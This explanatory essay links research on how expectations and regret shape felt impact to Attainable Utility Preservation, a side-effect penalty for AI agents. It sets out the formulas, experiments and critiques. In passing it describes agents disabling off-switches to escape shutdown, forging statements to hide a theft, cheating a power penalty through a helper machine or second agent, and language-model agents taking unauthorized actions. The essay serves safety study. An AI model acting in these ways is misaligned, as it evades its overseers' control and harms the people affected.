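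Another version of the gambles does separate the accounts. In it, a second spinner showed what the rejected gamble would have paid. The two spinners were independent, so the second result had no effect on what participants had won. Under Turner's formula it should add no impact, and the "no coulds" rule excludes options that the agent didn't take. But people felt less pleasure when the rejected gamble paid more, and this regret was usually larger than disappointment. Turner's account could explain some regret if a bad choice lowered people's estimate of how well they would choose in future, but a spinner result gives them little reason to lower it. A better defense is that regret changes how we feel about an outcome without increasing its impact, though pleasure ratings can't be used to test this.

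Expectations also shape happiness over a run of events. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, found that people's happiness during a gambling task depended on their recent expectations and on the errors in them, and not on how much they had earned so far. The finding held up among 18,420 participants. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, a preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021), mostly confirmed it, according to FORRT's entry on *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* in an online atlas of replications. For tasks without guaranteed rewards, *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives the model as

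$$\text{happiness}(t) = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,EV_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,RPE_j.$$

$EV_j$ is the average return of the gamble chosen on trial $j$, and $RPE_j$, the reward prediction error, is what the gamble paid minus that average. The forgetting factor $\gamma$ makes older trials count for less. The error term is again felt impact, but added up over trials, so a happiness rating reflects the total of recent impacts, not just the latest one.

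This could explain another result that Mellers reports. The experimenter secretly controlled the earnings of two groups that faced identical gambles at certain points. One group's earnings rose to $28 and fell back, while the other's sank to −$28 and recovered. A $1 win gave less pleasure to people on a losing run. The win presumably changed both groups' expectations by the same amount, so the difference in pleasure must come from what went before. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, mention a related proposal, that mood tracks whether the environment is getting better or worse.

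Blain and Rutledge's own experiment is harder to reconcile with Turner's claim. Their 75 participants repeatedly bet on one of two cars. The screen showed the random number of points each car would pay if it won, but participants had to learn each car's chance of winning from experience. Suppose they think a car has an 80% chance of winning. A win then beats the expectation by 50 − 40 = 10 points if the car pays 50, and by 5 − 4 = 1 point if it pays 5. If participants want points, Turner's claim implies that felt impact should be ten times larger in the first case. But happiness followed the surprise about winning, which is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in both cases, more closely than the surprise about points. When the better car stayed the same, a model based on winning explained 50% of the variation in happiness and one based on points explained 38%. When the better car kept switching, the figures were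 44% and 39%.

The participants' choices suggest that they cared about the points as well as winning, since they often bet on the less likely car when it offered enough points. Blain and Rutledge think happiness depends on whatever people need to learn about, which here was the cars' chances and not the points shown on the screen. But the role of expectations is also uncertain in this experiment. A model that used only recent wins and losses, without expectations, did almost as well when the best car stayed the same and at least as well when it switched.

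## From felt impact to a penalty for AI agents

To penalize side effects, a designer needs a quantity that the agent can compute before it acts. Even a perfect theory of how people react to news wouldn't provide one. Turner proposes Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP), which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals.

AUP is older than "The Gears of Impact", so Turner didn't derive the penalty from his account of felt impact. He introduced AUP in 2018 in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, hoping that it would also discourage an AI from improving itself, protecting itself and acquiring resources. He announced a simpler version in a later post, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) set out that version in February 2019, eight months before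 "The Gears of Impact". On AXRP, Turner recalled that when he wrote the 2019 paper, he had no formal idea why preserving an agent's ability to pursue random goals should prevent the side effects that people care about. He wrote *Reframing Impact* partly because he thought his 2018 post had explained AUP badly.

### The formula

The designer supplies a primary reward function $R$, which covers the task, and auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which stand for other goals. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the return the agent would get for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

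$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

and the agent maximizes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

As in other impact measures, $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight on the penalty. The penalty is divided by the scale because units of reward are arbitrary. Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both the penalty and the scale, so the agent's behavior stays the same.

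Suppose a robot is about to push a crate into a corner, where it will be permanently stuck. One auxiliary goal rewards the robot for having the crate by the window, and the other for standing by the door. If the robot does nothing this turn, it could still get 8 for the first goal and 12 for the second. After the push, it could get 0 for the first and 13 for the second, because the push brings it a step closer to the door. The total change is |0 − 8| + |13 − 12| = 9 and the scale is 8 + 12 = 20, so with $\lambda$ = 0.67 the penalty reduces the robot's reward by 0.67 × 9/20 ≈ 0.30. If the robot instead pushes the crate to the side, where the crate can still be moved, the two goals might be worth 7 and 13, and the penalty is only 0.67 × 2/20 ≈ 0.07. The robot will therefore push the crate to the side unless taking the longer route lowers its reward by more than the 0.23 difference, even though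 no one told it to protect the crate.

The robot is also penalized for getting closer to the door, even though nobody minds if it becomes more capable of doing what they want. Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability because a penalty on losses alone would miss an agent escaping shutdown. An agent that is about to be shut off can't achieve anything, so escaping raises its ability to achieve almost every goal.

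### How AUP differs from felt impact

Felt impact depends on a person's own goal, while AUP uses the robot's ability to achieve goals that nobody needs to have. Filan objected on AXRP that when a robot breaks someone's vase, the owner seems to lose something, not the robot. Turner replied that a human's available actions are hard to specify, whereas the designer already knows the robot's. The robot's abilities can stand in for the owner's as long as the owner can correct the robot, because if it can still do the right thing and people can still tell it to, their prospects can't fall very far. The two sets of abilities match only loosely, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner, and the substitution fails if the owner loses control of the robot. It should also work better for objective impact than for value impact. Being destroyed ruins nearly every auxiliary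 goal, but turning pebbles into obsidian matters only if some of those goals depend on pebbles.

Felt impact and AUP also use different baselines. Felt impact compares a person's new estimate with the old one, while AUP compares acting now with doing nothing now. If a household knows that its robot breaks a plate every Tuesday, the next breakage has no felt impact, but AUP still penalizes the robot for it. A storm that nobody forecast may have a large felt impact, but AUP gives the robot no penalty for it. This suits a penalty, which should depend on what the agent causes, whether or not it surprises anyone.

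The inaction baseline also has a problem. Filan described a case from Krakovna's work in which a robot opens the front door to go out, and the wind will break a vase unless the robot closes the door. Once the door is open, closing it changes what the robot can achieve compared with doing nothing, so the robot is penalized for preventing the damage. Turner had no clean solution. He wanted the baseline to allow for people's reactions to the robot, but the baseline doesn't distinguish those reactions from the effects of the wind.

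The third difference is that felt impact, under the "no coulds" rule, depends on what people predict they will do, while AUP uses optimal values. AUP needs optimal values because the agent will never pursue most of its auxiliary goals. The agent's predicted return for "crate by the window" is whatever reward it happens to collect while doing something else, which is a poor measure of what it has made impossible.

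Comparing optimal values can miss a large effect, though. Suppose an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so acting now barely changes the optimal value for that goal. With a discount factor of 0.996, Turner and colleagues get a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, compared with 250 if the alternative were shutdown. They address this by having the agent simulate several steps of inaction. It then compares disabling the switch and waiting afterward with waiting the whole time, which leads to shutdown.

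### Why not penalize felt impact directly?

Penalizing an agent for the changes it causes in people's own estimates of what they can attain could reward it for hiding what it did. A theft has no felt impact until the owner notices it, so an agent that steals savings worth 80 to her can avoid a penalty of 80 by forging her bank statements. The agent does better by forging them unless doing so reduces its other rewards by more than 80. The penalty also discourages honesty, because an agent that tells her about somebody else's theft lowers her estimate and is penalized for it.

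The closest example to this argument in the discussions of Turner's sequence is distracting people from bad news. Turner's stated reason for using the robot's abilities was that a human's actions are hard to specify, not the risk of concealment. But AUP removes the incentive to conceal in this case. Stolen money makes an agent more able to achieve other goals even if forged statements keep the owner from noticing the theft.

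Turner told Filan that AUP does little against manipulation, except where an agent would manipulate people to gain power. He thought some versions would help keep an agent from resisting its off-switch, but he wouldn't call a sufficiently capable AUP agent *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it.

### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time for up to 20 steps. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and received a hidden 2-point deduction if it caused the side effect being tested. They drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, using no information about crates, people or switches. They compared full AUP with an ordinary learning agent, relative reachability (which penalizes lost access to states), and versions of AUP that each changed one design choice.

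| Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Ordinary agent |
| Bumping into a person | Ordinary agent |
| Disabling the off-switch | Ordinary agent, relative reachability, AUP without simulated waiting, AUP with a starting-state baseline, AUP that penalizes only losses |
| Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Relative reachability, AUP that compares with never having acted |
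| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with a starting-state baseline |

Full AUP passed all five tests. The conveyor belt test shows why the baseline matters. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an agent that uses inaction as its baseline keeps being penalized while the vase is intact. To avoid this penalty, it puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward for the rescue.

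These results are weaker evidence for attainable utility than they appear in the table. Turner and colleagues credited AUP's advantage to its baseline and to its also penalizing gains, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same design choices. The more surprising result was that five random auxiliary goals were enough. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, finding one that protects a crate should take an enormous number of random goals.

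### SafeLife

The gridworlds had dozens of states, so AUP might have worked only because random goals could cover most of them. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a much harder test, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow, die and spread across a grid. They thought AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing worlds. Six months later, Turner and colleagues applied it to this game.

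Their agent earned points for building gray patterns or removing red ones. Its reward didn't depend on the green patterns, and the experimenters measured side effects by comparing where the green cells ended up with where they would have been without the agent. Random goals over all these states would have been too hard to learn, so the agent moved around at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

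| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Remarkably, one uninformative goal could do this. Turner and colleagues suspected that wrecking the patterns makes many goals harder to achieve at once, so tracking almost any one of those goals will reveal the damage. But the choice of goal mattered. When they replaced the learned number with a random projection of the screen, side effects fell substantially only in the last task.

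A simple penalty for changing cells from their initial state also avoided more side effects than AUP in two of the tasks where nothing moved by itself, though it earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, agents trained with this penalty usually wandered and earned no reward. AUP therefore had the clearest advantage where the world changes on its own. AUP's default $\lambda$ was also close to values large enough to make the agent stop moving. In the main experiments, the agents played the same levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when they trained on more levels.

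### Penalizing gains in power

For more capable AI, Turner was less concerned about vases than about power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. His *catastrophic convergence conjecture* is that goals that don't match ours tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If that is right, an agent with no incentive to gain power should have no incentive to cause a catastrophe, even if its goal is wrong. For example, such an agent built to make paperclips could improve its production a little, but it couldn't cover the country with factories.

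A natural way to measure power is to use survival as the only auxiliary goal. In 2020, Turner pointed out how a very intelligent agent might cheat. It could build a machine that steps in whenever the agent tries to survive for longer than it originally could. Its measured ability to survive would stay flat while it gained as much power as it liked for its real goal. He therefore proposed to penalize the agent for becoming better at achieving its own primary goal:

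$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $s_a$ is the state after acting, $s_\varnothing$ is the state after doing nothing, and $V^*_R$ is the most the agent can still achieve for its own goal. Neither $V^*_R$ term in the numerator includes the reward for the current step, so the agent can do its job without being penalized for it.

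Suppose an agent can make 190 paperclips if it spends this turn building a factory, and 188 if it idles first and builds the factory next turn. Building now raises the number it can still make by 2. Idling would lose it 190 − 188 = 2 paperclips, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the gain divided by this loss, or $\lambda$ × 2/2 = $\lambda$. If the agent bends one paperclip by hand instead, it has that paperclip and can still make 188 more, just as if it had idled, so it incurs no penalty. Turner would start with a very large $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent did something useful. This is safe only if catastrophic plans incur a much larger penalty than useful ones, so that the useful ones become worthwhile first.

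Turner's main evidence was the off-switch gridworld. AUP with the one-step comparison disabled the switch for any $\lambda$ up to 1, whereas the new version did so only up to 0.125. One commenter objected that the new version can't prevent ordinary side effects even in principle, since breaking a vase doesn't make the agent better at its task. Stuart Armstrong raised a more serious problem. An agent could build a second agent that pursues the same goal and restricts what the first one can do. The penalty covers only the first agent's abilities, so it doesn't limit how powerful the second becomes. Turner basically agreed. None of his other improvements had fixed the problem, which he took as some evidence, though not strong, that it was harder to fix.

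### Doubts about impact measures

Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner in 2019, though he wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core problems of AI alignment. Turner responded by asking on LessWrong why people were pessimistic about this work.

Several replies concerned what the measure would pick up in the real world. Filan pointed out that switching on an important computer changes the air around it, then the weather, then who meets whom and which children are born. He argued that every action would therefore have a huge impact unless the designer specified which differences matter, and a designer who could do that might as well teach the AI human values directly. Krakovna worried that random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner asked what would happen if survival were the only auxiliary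 goal, and Krakovna granted that her worry didn't apply to that case. But Turner later showed that a clever agent could cheat on the survival goal, so narrowing the set of goals to exclude irrelevant details also makes the measure easier to get around.

Other replies would apply even to a good measure of impact. Rohin Shah doubted that a penalty could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful work. A forum member called Vaniver noted that if the primary goal badly overvalues some outcome, the agent will accept even a correct penalty to get it. Abram Demski preferred *mild optimization*, in which an agent doesn't push its objective as far as it can, because a strong optimizer will find any loophole in a slightly wrong penalty. Paul Christiano expected things to go wrong gradually, as the world became too complicated for people to steer, without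 any single AI having a larger impact than its designers intended.

The SafeLife result partly addresses Shah's concern about usefulness, because the agent still did its task. It also bears on Wei Dai's prediction that impact measures would work in toy models and fail in the real world, although a game of cells is still closer to a toy model than to the real world. It doesn't bear on Vaniver's or Christiano's point.

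When Turner finished *Reframing Impact* in 2020, he thought it 65% likely that some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide class of real-world tasks, for agents below human level. He put the catastrophic convergence conjecture at 70%. Assuming it holds, he was 85% confident that the ideal form of AUP prevents catastrophe, which implies an overall probability of at least 0.70 × 0.85 ≈ 60%. These figures are for the idea of AUP rather than a particular equation, and he gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula avoiding catastrophe exists, even setting aside whether training would produce an agent that follows it.

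His confidence didn't last. On AXRP in 2021, he said he was more worried that a trained agent might not pursue the objective its designers gave it, a problem AUP doesn't address. He later added notes to the posts on AUP rejecting their assumption that reward functions specify an agent's goals. He now thought that rewards shape how an AI behaves during training, and that the AI needn't end up wanting reward. Looking back in October 2024, he was fond of the work but found its suggested uses quaint. He had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and agents competing in simulated games, but it had come from learning language.

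### Language-model agents and human power

Language-model agents have side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The agent changed or sent something the user hadn't authorized in 15.2% of all 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Most of the successful runs with unauthorized effects involved ambiguous requests. For example, the user asked the agent to forward "Alice's email" when there were two, and the agent should have asked which one. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still had an unauthorized effect.

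The benchmark counts every change that isn't on an explicit list of permitted changes, regardless of how serious it is. This avoids having to define impact, but someone has to write the list for every task. Although AUP was meant to spare designers this work, it probably wouldn't help much here, because forwarding the wrong email can be a disaster for the user and still leave the agent just as able to do everything else. Turner expected AUP to have trouble with agents that don't physically handle the things they affect.

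Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the form of Turner's penalty to language models. They replaced the optimal values with scores from other evaluators, and their system raises $\lambda$ after a harmful action and lowers it after harmless ones. In one text adventure, five smaller models scored each option on matters such as harm and honesty. The share of moves with avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, while reward stayed about the same (54.0 to 55.5). A stricter setting lowered violations to 6.2% and reward to 39.5. However, the smaller models judged the actions rather than what the agent could still achieve afterwards. The baseline was whichever option had the fewest violations, so the system also needed to know in advance what counts as harm. The experiment supports comparing actions with a cautious default, but it doesn't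 test attainable utility.

Other researchers have gone back to the question of whose abilities should count. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines human power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and proposes that an AI should increase it without maximizing it too hard. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* extends this to whole populations by combining power fairly across people and over time. This approach measures people's abilities directly instead of using the robot's as a stand-in, but the AI needs a model of what people can do, which Turner didn't know how to specify.

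People can also be worse off without losing any abilities. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, counts it as disempowerment when an assistant pressures someone into adopting a view that isn't their own, for example on whether economic needs should override environmental protection. That person may be as capable as before, so a measure of what they could achieve might not change.
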